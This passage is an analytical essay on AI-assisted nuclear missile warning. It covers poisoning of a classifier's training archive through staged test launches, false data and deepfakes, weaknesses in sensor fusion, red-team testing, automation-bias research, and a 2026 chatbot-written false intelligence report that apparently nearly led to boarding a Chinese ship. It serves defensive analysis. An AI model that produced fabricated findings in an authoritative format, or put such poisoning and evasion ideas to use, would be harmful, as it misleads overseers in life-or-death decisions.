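Poisoning a missile-warning archive would be harder. Five per cent of the 100,000 tracks in Northrop Grumman's trial is 5,000, which is a lot for an insider to alter unnoticed, though a smaller share might be enough. The attacker would also need a trigger they could reproduce during a real launch.

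An adversary could mislead the classifier without an insider, because its own test launches go into the archive. A country that always tested a missile with one flight profile and attacked with another would leave the classifier with misleading examples. The same weakness existed in 1980, when satellites also compared plumes with those of earlier Soviet launches. Frequent retraining could make it worse, because a system that retrains automatically could learn from staged events before an analyst had examined them. The Defense Innovation Unit lists automated retraining as a point in a bidder's favour.

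### False data inside the network

The accidents of 1979 and 1980 showed that false data inside the computers could bypass the sensors. An intruder could make a false attack more convincing than a broken chip could, by sending every command post the same plausible numbers in the order that a real attack would produce.

Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could handle a real attack after a burst of false data. They didn't name an adversary, but their question also applies to sabotage. An attacker could create such a burst, wait until the crews were searching for the fault, and then launch. The crews' experience in June 1980 would have encouraged them to dismiss the second warning.

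How much an intruder could achieve depends on where the data paths meet. In 1980, someone who controlled NORAD's computers could have falsified the radar evidence of an ICBM attack for every command post, but the satellite data sent directly to the posts would still have shown no launches. There are no published success rates for this kind of attack, and the main difficulty would be getting into a closed military network. Zhou and colleagues excluded attacks on communication links and fusion software from their tests.

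### Forged reports and images

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), the nuclear security analyst Erin Dumbacher describes officials who receive a warning and then look beyond the sensors for context, checking foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media. A deepfake, a convincing forgery of a video, image or recording, could make a Russian missile test look like the start of an attack. She cites two forged videos, one from 2022 of Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their weapons and one from 2023 of Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation.

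These examples show that forgeries can spread during a war, but they don't show that forgeries can deceive a warning centre, since a forged video doesn't create a radar track. Forged intelligence could, however, reduce the number of sensors that an adversary has to deceive. The Cold War procedure that Blair described required two positive signs for high confidence in an attack, and a successful forgery would supply one of them.

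Dumbacher also warns that AI systems interpreting warning data could "hallucinate" an attack. The warning applies more to language models, which generate text, than to a filter that can only accept or reject tracks. She concludes that early warning should be off-limits for AI and that staff should confirm launches with only partial automation. But keeping AI out of the warning centre would not stop a deepfake from reaching a president's phone.

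Software that reads intelligence reports can be deceived by the number of forgeries as well as by their realism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that forgeries have become more realistic and that someone can now produce more of them at short notice. Suppose ten reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the software treats them as independent, their combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into a probability of 98 per cent. If one forger wrote all ten, they are worth no more as evidence than a single report. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned software would read classified reports, which are harder to forge than social media posts, but several classified reports can still be based on the same public video.

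### What learned models add

Deception was a risk before machine learning, and fixed rules are vulnerable to it too. An adversary who knows that a rule requires a bright source in a missile field can supply one. But the designers can read the rule and list what would satisfy it. They can also choose rules that are hard to satisfy, such as one that requires the source to climb to 200 km.

The weak points of a learned model are harder to list because they come from patterns in the data that nobody selected. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report that neural networks for identifying targets in radar images rely too much on the background. A developer checking what such a network had learned about vehicles might not think to test the ground around them. Similarly, a missile-warning classifier might rely partly on features of the usual test sites.

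A system that fuses radar, video and intelligence reports needs protection for all three inputs and for the software that combines them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the steps of aligning and combining the data give attackers additional openings.

### Several sensors, one program

Defenders of fusion reply that deceiving several physically different sensors at once is very hard. This argument is strong when the adversary wants to fake an attack. If an adversary has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving the satellites and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of deceiving the radars, the chance of deceiving both is 1 per cent.

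| Rule | Chance of creating a false attack | Chance of hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report | 1% | 19% |
| Either sensor is enough | 19% | 1% |

Dual phenomenology, which requires both sensors to detect an attack, makes an attack much harder to fake, but it also lets an adversary block confirmation of a real attack by deceiving only one sensor. Whether it helps therefore depends on the adversary's motive. Operators recover some of the lost protection if they can still see the report from the sensor that wasn't deceived.

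Experiments on cars show that an attacker can deceive several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used a single object to attack a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 papers on the security of self-driving cars, includes a study that made objects invisible to both camera and lidar. But a car's sensors all observe the same object at close range. A warning satellite and a distant radar detect a missile minutes apart, so one altered object is much less likely to deceive both.

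The argument is weaker when every source passes through the same fusion software. If the adversary also has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over that software, the chance of creating a false attack under the first rule rises from 1 to about 6 per cent. Adding a third sensor would lower it only to about 5 per cent, because an adversary who controls the software can bypass every sensor, which makes it a source of common-cause failure.

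The program may also depend on one sensor far more than its designers intended, which is how Zhou and colleagues explain their results. The object detectors commonly proposed objects from the camera image first and kept only the radar points that matched. False radar points therefore did little damage, but the radar could not correct a bad image either. Missile-warning software that started every track from infrared data could have the same weakness, even if the display showed that two sensors had contributed.

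### Defences

Digital signatures are the best protection against false data inside the network, and the Defense Innovation Unit asks for certificate-based authentication "where needed". Developers could also sign each archived track and its label so that they could detect later tampering. But a signature can't reveal a false plume at the sensor or that a country staged its own test launches.

Separate channels limit what an intruder can achieve by tampering with the fusion software. Each type of sensor's assessment could reach commanders without passing through that software, as the direct satellite data did in 1980. NORAD installed monitors that alerted its staff whenever a real missile warning went out on critical lines, according to Hart and Goldwater. An intruder would then have had to defeat the monitors as well as the message system.

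Software can look for signs of deception, and Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether the sensors agree. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic signs, describes a detector that achieved an F1 score of up to 99 per cent, a measure that combines precision and recall. That is impressive, but the researchers designed the detector to find their own infrared attack, so they knew what to look for. A detector in a warning system would also flag some genuine data as deceptive, perhaps for years before anyone attempted a deception.

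Red-team tests, in which specialists attack the system as an adversary would, can find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. The testers should have full access to the classifier, since an adversary might steal it, and should try a range of thresholds, as Yong and colleagues did. They should also attack the sensors and the fusion software together. Even if every attack fails, the system may still be vulnerable. Three thousand failed attempts would show that random attempts succeed less than about once in 1,000, but an adversary needs only one successful input that the testers didn't try.

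Red teams also have to create realistic false attacks, and a simulated attack set off the alarm of November 1979. Red teams therefore need a copy of the system that is not connected to the live one, like the separate test centre that NORAD opened in 1980.

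## How operators respond to a machine's verdict

In many safeguards for warning software, the software shows an operator a doubtful track, or two results that disagree, and the operator decides what to make of them. How well this works depends on how operators respond when a machine has already given them an answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. Acting on a wrong alert is an error of commission. For example, a crew might confirm a false track because the classifier scored it at 99 per cent, although the object isn't climbing. Overlooking something because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission. For example, a crew might miss a real launch that the software labelled as sun glint.

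The opposite error is alarm fatigue, in which people dismiss correct alerts because so many earlier ones were wrong. Hospitals have the best data on it. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in five intensive care units. They reviewed nearly 13,000 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

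In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If a warning crew did this when 6 per cent of tracks were real, it would ignore 94 per cent of real launches. Crews must examine every event, so they would not ignore that many, but they might examine most events only briefly. A filter that removes false tracks should reduce this problem, though it may encourage automation bias instead.

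### Students, pilots and pathologists

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signaled when to respond. The researchers explained that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

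When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted an instruction from the aid, students followed the instruction 65 per cent of the time.

*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported similar errors by 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the events the automation failed to report. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that hadn't been there. Such false memories are worrying for missile warning, because command posts telephone the sensor sites to ask what the crews have seen.

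A second operator may not reduce automation bias much. In 2000 Skitka and her colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* The crews made errors of omission and commission as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. They found that the advice improved the estimates overall, but that wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting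 errors worse.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a military task on a much larger sample. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their first answer after receiving advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

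The researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so the result doesn't show whether a short course would be worse than none. It does suggest that experience with everyday AI tools is poor preparation for judging a machine's advice.

There is less evidence about military staff. European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop with a simulated nuclear crisis in which participants received uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants, all from the organisation's network of younger members, included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They discussed how group dynamics, ambiguity and the machine's outputs affected their judgement under pressure. Such a discussion can help find problems but can't measure how often a real crew would make an error.

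### How well these groups represent a warning crew

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with missile-warning crews. The pilots are probably the closest match, because they are trained professionals who monitor instruments for hours and follow checklists when something goes wrong. The students and the online volunteers had no such training, and their mistakes had no consequences.

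Warning crews also have protections that the experiments lacked. They can telephone other posts, some of which may have separate data, and several people at different sites would have to accept an error before it reached a leader. Crews also know that either confirming a false attack or missing a real one could be catastrophic, so the stakes don't clearly make them more or less sceptical of an alert.

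Other differences make the crews' task harder. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so they could check the aid against them. A crew has no infallible gauge, and its infrared data may come from the same sensor that misled the classifier. Automated aids also err far more often in laboratory studies than a mature warning system does, because researchers need enough errors to count. The figures of 41 and 65 per cent are good evidence that automation bias can be large, but poor estimates of its size in a warning centre.

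### The trouble with a very good filter

A better filter makes fewer errors, so operators get less practice in catching them and have less reason to look for them. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform flight tasks while an automated routine monitored the engines. People detected 82 per cent of the routine's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant.

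Rare things are harder to find, even without automation. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Later work with newly trained airport screeners found the same tendency.

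The next table shows how this could cancel the benefit of better software. It uses the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month and miss rates from Skitka's experiment. The miss rates are only illustrative, because the experiment did not compare filters of different quality.

| Filter is wrong on | Filter errors a month | Share operators fail to catch | Uncaught errors a year |
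|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 100 | 65 | 3% | 23 |
| 1 event in 1,000 | 6.5 | 41% | 32 |
| 1 event in 10,000 | 0.65 | 65% | 5 |

The filter in the second row is ten times better than the one in the first, yet more errors get past the operators. In the third row, the filter has improved so much that the operators' inattention no longer outweighs the gain. Even if they caught none of its errors, about eight a year would get through. Operators and software together may therefore improve far less than the software alone, though this is not a reason to reject good filters.

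Deferring to a good filter is often sensible, too. Suppose the software labels a track as harmless, and such labels are wrong once in 10,000 cases. The operator then notices something that is 100 times more likely if the track is a missile than if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the track is a missile are still only about 1 to 100, so an operator who accepts the label will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Operators will therefore learn from experience to defer, but they will have seen almost no cases in which deferring is disastrous.

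### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that protects troops and bases by shooting down aircraft and short-range missiles. Its crews have no role in warning of a nuclear attack, but they too must judge a computer's classification within minutes or less. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

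On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

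The inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. The battery was also operating alone because some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture that other units might have provided. Automation bias was only part of the explanation, since the classification rules, the identification equipment and the missing data links also contributed.

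On 2 April a battery shot down an American F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, a false track. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew were nominally supervising the machine but didn't realize that readying the launchers would let it fire.

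The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, so even a tiny error rate was likely to lead to the shooting down of a friendly aircraft. The panel recommended involving operators more and changing the displays and training to support this.

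### A Chinese ship in 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an intelligence report written with a chatbot circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after finding that the report was wrong.

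The analyst worked for a special operations command. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, the analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which military officials normally trust, and distributed it.

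The sources do not all support every part of the story. The table follows the breakdown given by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
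| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |

The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii where the information originated did not answer CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many other news reports repeat CNN's, so they don't independently confirm it. The claim that a false report led to preparations for an interception is fairly well supported, but the claim that it nearly caused a war is one person's judgement.

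The incident is relevant because the people planning the operation received a conclusion in a trusted format and apparently learned only later how the analyst had reached it. They didn't know about the chatbot, so they had no reason to ask about it. The incident did not involve missile warning, a sensor or a track classifier, and officials had time to examine the report before anyone boarded the ship.

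The case also fits the experiments in one respect. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts are used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. Some older officials blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster. These are insiders' opinions, but they suggest that familiarity and haste are worth testing in experiments with military staff.

### What a person in the loop can add

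Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. Vox argues that broad agreement on this promise obscures a subtler danger that remains even if humans make the final decision. A person who relies on software for the facts can only be as well informed as the software allows.

By Bayes' rule, an operator's agreement with the machine may add little evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, a satellite report raised the probability of attack to 9 per cent. Suppose an operator confirms 98 per cent of real attacks and, like Skitka's students, 65 per cent of wrong alerts. The operator's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the probability only to about 13 per cent. If the operator judged the evidence separately and confirmed only 10 per cent of wrong alerts, confirmation would raise the probability to 48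 per cent.

If a crew mostly follow the computer, their agreement with it adds little evidence. A commander who hears that "the computer and the crew both confirm it" may still count them as two independent sources. A radar that repeats the satellite's errors creates the same problem, but a crew's dependence on the computer is harder to measure.

The operator can do even less about information the software doesn't show, such as a launch it has hidden or the missile count behind a fused probability. The operator still has authority but lacks the information to use it well.

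People also make errors of their own. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reviews psychological research showing that mental shortcuts, biases and emotions can distort how people see risk and reward, even in decisions about war. Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin raised similar concerns in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), including that people's feelings respond weakly to very large numbers of deaths. Removing the software would therefore still leave an unreliable judge. The better aim is to arrange the work so that the person and the software are unlikely to make the same mistake.

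### Raw data and stated confidence

Part of the remedy is to show the sensor data beside the software's verdict, because an operator can't contradict a verdict without evidence. But Skitka's students had the correct gauges in front of them and still followed the aid most of the time.

People can also misread correct data. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew would have done better to trust the computer, or at least to check its display again.

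Both cases suggest that a display should show the few measurements most likely to prove the verdict wrong, instead of everything the sensors recorded. For a possible missile, it could plot the object's altitude over time beside the curve a real missile would follow. An operator could then see in seconds if the object was not climbing.

Written explanations from the software are less promising. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

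Showing operators the software's confidence has worked better, though the results are mixed. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who could see the aid's confidence change over time stalled less often. But in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model without making their final decisions more accurate.

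In missile warning, a confidence score would help only when it was well calibrated, and it may not be for unfamiliar inputs such as the very bright source described earlier. An operator who had learned to trust high scores would then be most easily misled in new situations.

### Judging before the machine does

Operators could record their own judgement before they see the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, such as making them wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Those who generally enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

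People who make their own judgement first may still change it when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which volunteers saw brief aerial images of possible targets and decided whether each was an enemy. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

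The operator's first judgement would still be valuable if the system recorded it. The next command post could then see that the operator had classified the track as harmless before the software scored it as a missile. That record would be closer to an independent source than the operator's final answer.

Making a first judgement takes operators time. At about nine events an hour, they could not study every track without losing the benefit of the filter. They could study one track in ten, or roughly one an hour, which would keep them in practice and provide a running measure of how often they disagree with the software. For any event that might threaten North America, a 20-second first judgement would be an acceptable delay against ICBMs but a serious one against a missile from a nearby submarine.

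### Planting test alarms

Airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback that real work seldom provides. Wolfe and his colleagues (2007) tested a related method in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* and found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

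A warning centre could plant wrong verdicts in the same way, for instance by labelling an archived launch as glint. One a day would give operators about 30 errors a month instead of the 0.65 in the last row of the table. The developers would also learn what share of errors each crew catches, a figure nobody has published for warning crews.

Planting single mislabelled tracks, which the software removes before any message leaves the operator's console, is much safer than planting whole attacks. If a centre simulated one attack a month, and false alarms serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference came at the 1979–80 rate of 2.7 a year, about 82 per cent of the alarming displays would be tests. Crews would soon assume that any attack on the screen was a test, and they might respond slowly to a real one. Realistic tests also have to stay off the live network, as NORAD learned in 1979.

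### "I do not trust this reading"

Operators must sometimes either confirm or reject a report. When the evidence is unclear, they are likely to follow the machine's verdict. A third option, neither confirming nor rejecting, would let them pass the report on without supporting it, and the next post would know that the human check was inconclusive.

No one seems to have tested this option directly with warning crews, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. Choosing it has to trigger a specific action, such as a call to a second sensor site or a comparison with the direct data, because crews could otherwise use it to avoid responsibility. Managers would also need to watch how often crews choose it, since a sudden rise might mean that the classifier was receiving data unlike its archive or that someone was trying to deceive it.

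The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have benefited from an option to report doubt, since the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited. But they believed that a missile was flying towards them and that they had about a minute. Warning crews don't fire weapons, so they can report doubt more easily. Their superiors would have to accept that answer, even in a crisis, and not press for a yes or no.

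## Whether fewer false alarms means less risk of war

The main reason to want fewer false alarms is that one might lead to a mistaken launch. But a false alarm can cause a launch only if operators report it as real and leaders then act on it, and better warning software may change how both groups behave.

### One rate and two probabilities

The simplest model multiplies three numbers:

mistaken launches a year = serious false alarms a year × chance that operators pass one on as real × chance that leaders then launch.

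Suppose there are 100 serious false alarms a year, close to the rate of possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted. If operators pass 0.1 per cent of them to leaders, who launch in 1 per cent of those cases, there will be one mistaken launch every 1,000 years on average. Both probabilities are invented, and the table shows the results for other values.

| Case | False alarms a year | Passed on as real | Leaders launch | Mistaken launches |
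|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Fewer alarms, same behaviour | 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 years |
| Operators pass on a larger share | 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Leaders wait for more evidence | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 years |
| State adopts launch on warning | 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 500 years |

A fivefold cut in false alarms does not reduce the risk of war if the chance that operators pass each one on rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. Operators who trust a good filter might become that much less careful, but the chance can also rise without any change in their behaviour. Suppose that 80 of 100 false alarms are so unconvincing that operators never pass them on, and that they pass on 0.5 per cent of the other 20. The average across all 100 is then 0.1 per cent. A filter that removes exactly those 80 cuts false alarms fivefold,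 but it can prevent a launch only by giving operators more time for the other 20.

Leaders also have good reason to take each alarm more seriously when false ones are rare. In the earlier example, a satellite report raised the probability of attack to 9 per cent. If better software cut the satellite's false reports from 1 to 0.2 per cent of harmless alerts, the same report would raise it to 32 per cent. A leader who became more willing to act on such a report would be reasoning correctly, but about two in three of these reports would still be false.

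### What the published models found

Two groups have tried to replace invented numbers with data. Wallace and colleagues used NORAD's false-alarm records from the years around 1980 to estimate the risk if both superpowers adopted launch on warning. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would then have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

This figure doesn't account for how often crises occur or how likely a leader would be to launch, so it isn't the probability of a war. If such alarms arrive at random, a 50 per cent chance of at least one during a crisis means an average of 0.69 per crisis. Cutting that average to a fifth would lower the chance to 13 per cent.

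Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, added the missing steps. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. The table lists the most important inputs.

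| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences a year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences a year | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm, in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No past cases |
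| The same chance in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

The average result was a 2 per cent chance of mistaken launch per year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. In a second version, Barrett and his co-authors assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, which lowered the average to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

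The historical record constrains these figures only loosely. No such war occurred between 1975 and 2012, which rules out an annual chance above 8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 per cent. If the annual chance were 2 per cent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch between 1975 and 2012 would have been 53 per cent.

### How weak the inputs are

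Nobody knows how likely a leader would be to launch, and this is one of the inputs that matter most. For calm times, Barrett and his co-authors treated every probability as equally likely beforehand and then updated on the record. With this method, if something has happened in none of n cases, the average estimate of its probability is

1 / (n + 2).

The estimated chance of a launch is one in three, based on counting the Norwegian rocket as one case in which a leader considered launching and didn't. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin considered it at all. If Podvig is right, there are no such cases and the estimate rises to one in two, so learning that a famous near miss was less serious would make a launch look more likely. The estimate therefore contains almost no information. Assuming instead that leaders would launch on 1 per cent of such alarms makes the calm-time risk about 33 times lower.

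The other data is more than four decades old and covers only seven years of American conferences, yet the model applies it to Russia as well. Barrett and his co-authors advise paying more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers have used this kind of analysis successfully for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that applying it to nuclear deterrence is much harder. He still values it because it can reveal routes to nuclear war that analysts might otherwise overlook. Finding those routes is a better use of these models than quoting their annual percentages.

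When Barrett and colleagues lowered the rate of false alarms in their model, the risk fell by a smaller proportion, but this doesn't support the break-even argument. It happened mainly because they used the formula above to estimate how often a Threat Assessment Conference would lead to a Missile Attack Conference, and they lowered the rate for past years as well as future ones. The formula gives a 1 in 34 chance that staff will accept the next false alarm if they have rejected all 32 so far, and a 1 in 8 chance if there have been only six. New software would not change the number of past alarms, so this offset wouldn't occur. The model contains no evidence about whether operators are more likely to believe an alarm when alarms are rare.

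### Why crises matter so much

In the model, with average inputs, the United States and Russia are in crisis for about 14 hours a year. Those hours account for roughly half of the estimated risk, which makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as a normal day. If leaders would never launch in calm times, crises account for all of the risk.

Barrett and his co-authors assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm times but act on one in a crisis. They also assume that a routine alarm becomes dangerous in a crisis if staff can't resolve it before the time for a decision runs out. The chance of this is

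e^(−w/y),

where w is the decision time and y is the average time staff need to resolve an alarm. The authors put y between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. The next table uses their most likely decision times and adds a column for faster staff or software.

| Apparent attack in a crisis | Decision time | Unresolved if y = 3.5 minutes | Unresolved if y = 2.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs against the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% | 0.03% |
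| ICBMs against Russia | 16 minutes | 1% | 0.2% |
| Submarine missiles against the United States | 3 minutes | 42% | 30% |
| Submarine missiles against Russia | Almost none | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Software that helped staff resolve alarms a minute faster would help a lot with apparent ICBM attacks, where the danger is already small. It would help much less with apparent submarine missile attacks, which account for most of the unresolved alarms. At the model's middle conference rate, each country would have about nine Missile Display Conferences in a three-week crisis, so even a moderate chance of failing to resolve any one of them in time would mean a larger chance of at least one failure during the crisis.

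Changing where the submarines patrol would help more. According to Barrett and colleagues, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. This would require no improvement in the sensors or software.

The model probably understates the difference between crisis and calm in one respect, because it uses the same alarm rate for both. Real crises bring more exercises, more missile movements and perhaps deliberate interference with satellites. A classifier that had worked well for years might therefore first be exposed to unfamiliar conditions during a crisis, when an error would be most dangerous.

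### Waiting longer or firing sooner

If better warning gives leaders more time, they can wait longer before responding. For an apparent submarine attack on the United States, increasing the decision time from three minutes to five would lower the chance of an unresolved alarm from 42 to 24 per cent. Leaders who trusted their sensors might also be willing to wait for a radar to confirm a satellite report.

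But military planners could use the same two minutes to prepare a faster response, or to make a launch possible where there had been too little time before. A system with few false alarms might also persuade a cautious government that launch on warning is safe enough to adopt.

The Cold War record gives the pessimists some support. Infrared satellites roughly doubled the warning time for an ICBM attack, and both superpowers developed the ability to launch their own missiles before an attack landed, which they could hardly have done with radar alone. But the satellites weren't the only reason they did so. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the risks of launch on warning to American war plans that required the rapid destruction of "time urgent" targets, such as missile bases and command centres. Missiles that might not survive an attack could not be relied on to destroy those targets,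 however accurate the warning was.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is the best current test of whether better warning changes a state's posture. For decades it planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon's recent annual reports on China's military describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would detect an attack and fire back before the first warhead exploded. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the launch. The Pentagon also judges that China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

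The new posture would have been impossible without the satellites and radars, so the case supports the claim that better warning lets a state adopt launch on warning. It doesn't show that better warning was the motive. Chinese planners have worried for years that American precision weapons and missile defences could leave them with too few missiles to retaliate, and silos are easy to find and target. The timing is consistent with the government first deciding that its missiles were vulnerable and then building the sensors it needed.

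There is no evidence that a lower false-alarm rate influenced the decision. The Pentagon's account is also an adversary's assessment, and the Chinese government says its nuclear policy hasn't changed. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise gives little protection against a false alarm, because a leader who believes an attack is under way would regard a launch as retaliation.

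If the leaders of a state in China's position always wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the chance that they launch on a false alarm is close to zero, however many alarms there are. Once they are prepared to launch on warning, that chance rises, and no realistic cut in false alarms can bring it back to where it was. Good software would still be valuable to a state that had already made this change, since it would otherwise rely on bad software for its warnings.

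### Where flights take seven minutes

Some nuclear-armed neighbours have too little time for any of this. For a short-range ballistic missile on its most efficient path, the time in free flight is roughly

t = √(2R/g),

where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 km apart, which gives a little over six minutes, plus about a minute while the engines burn. Marsh's steps for detecting a missile, confirming it with a second sensor and assessing the result take six to ten minutes. At best a leader would have about a minute left, before subtracting the time needed to carry out an order.

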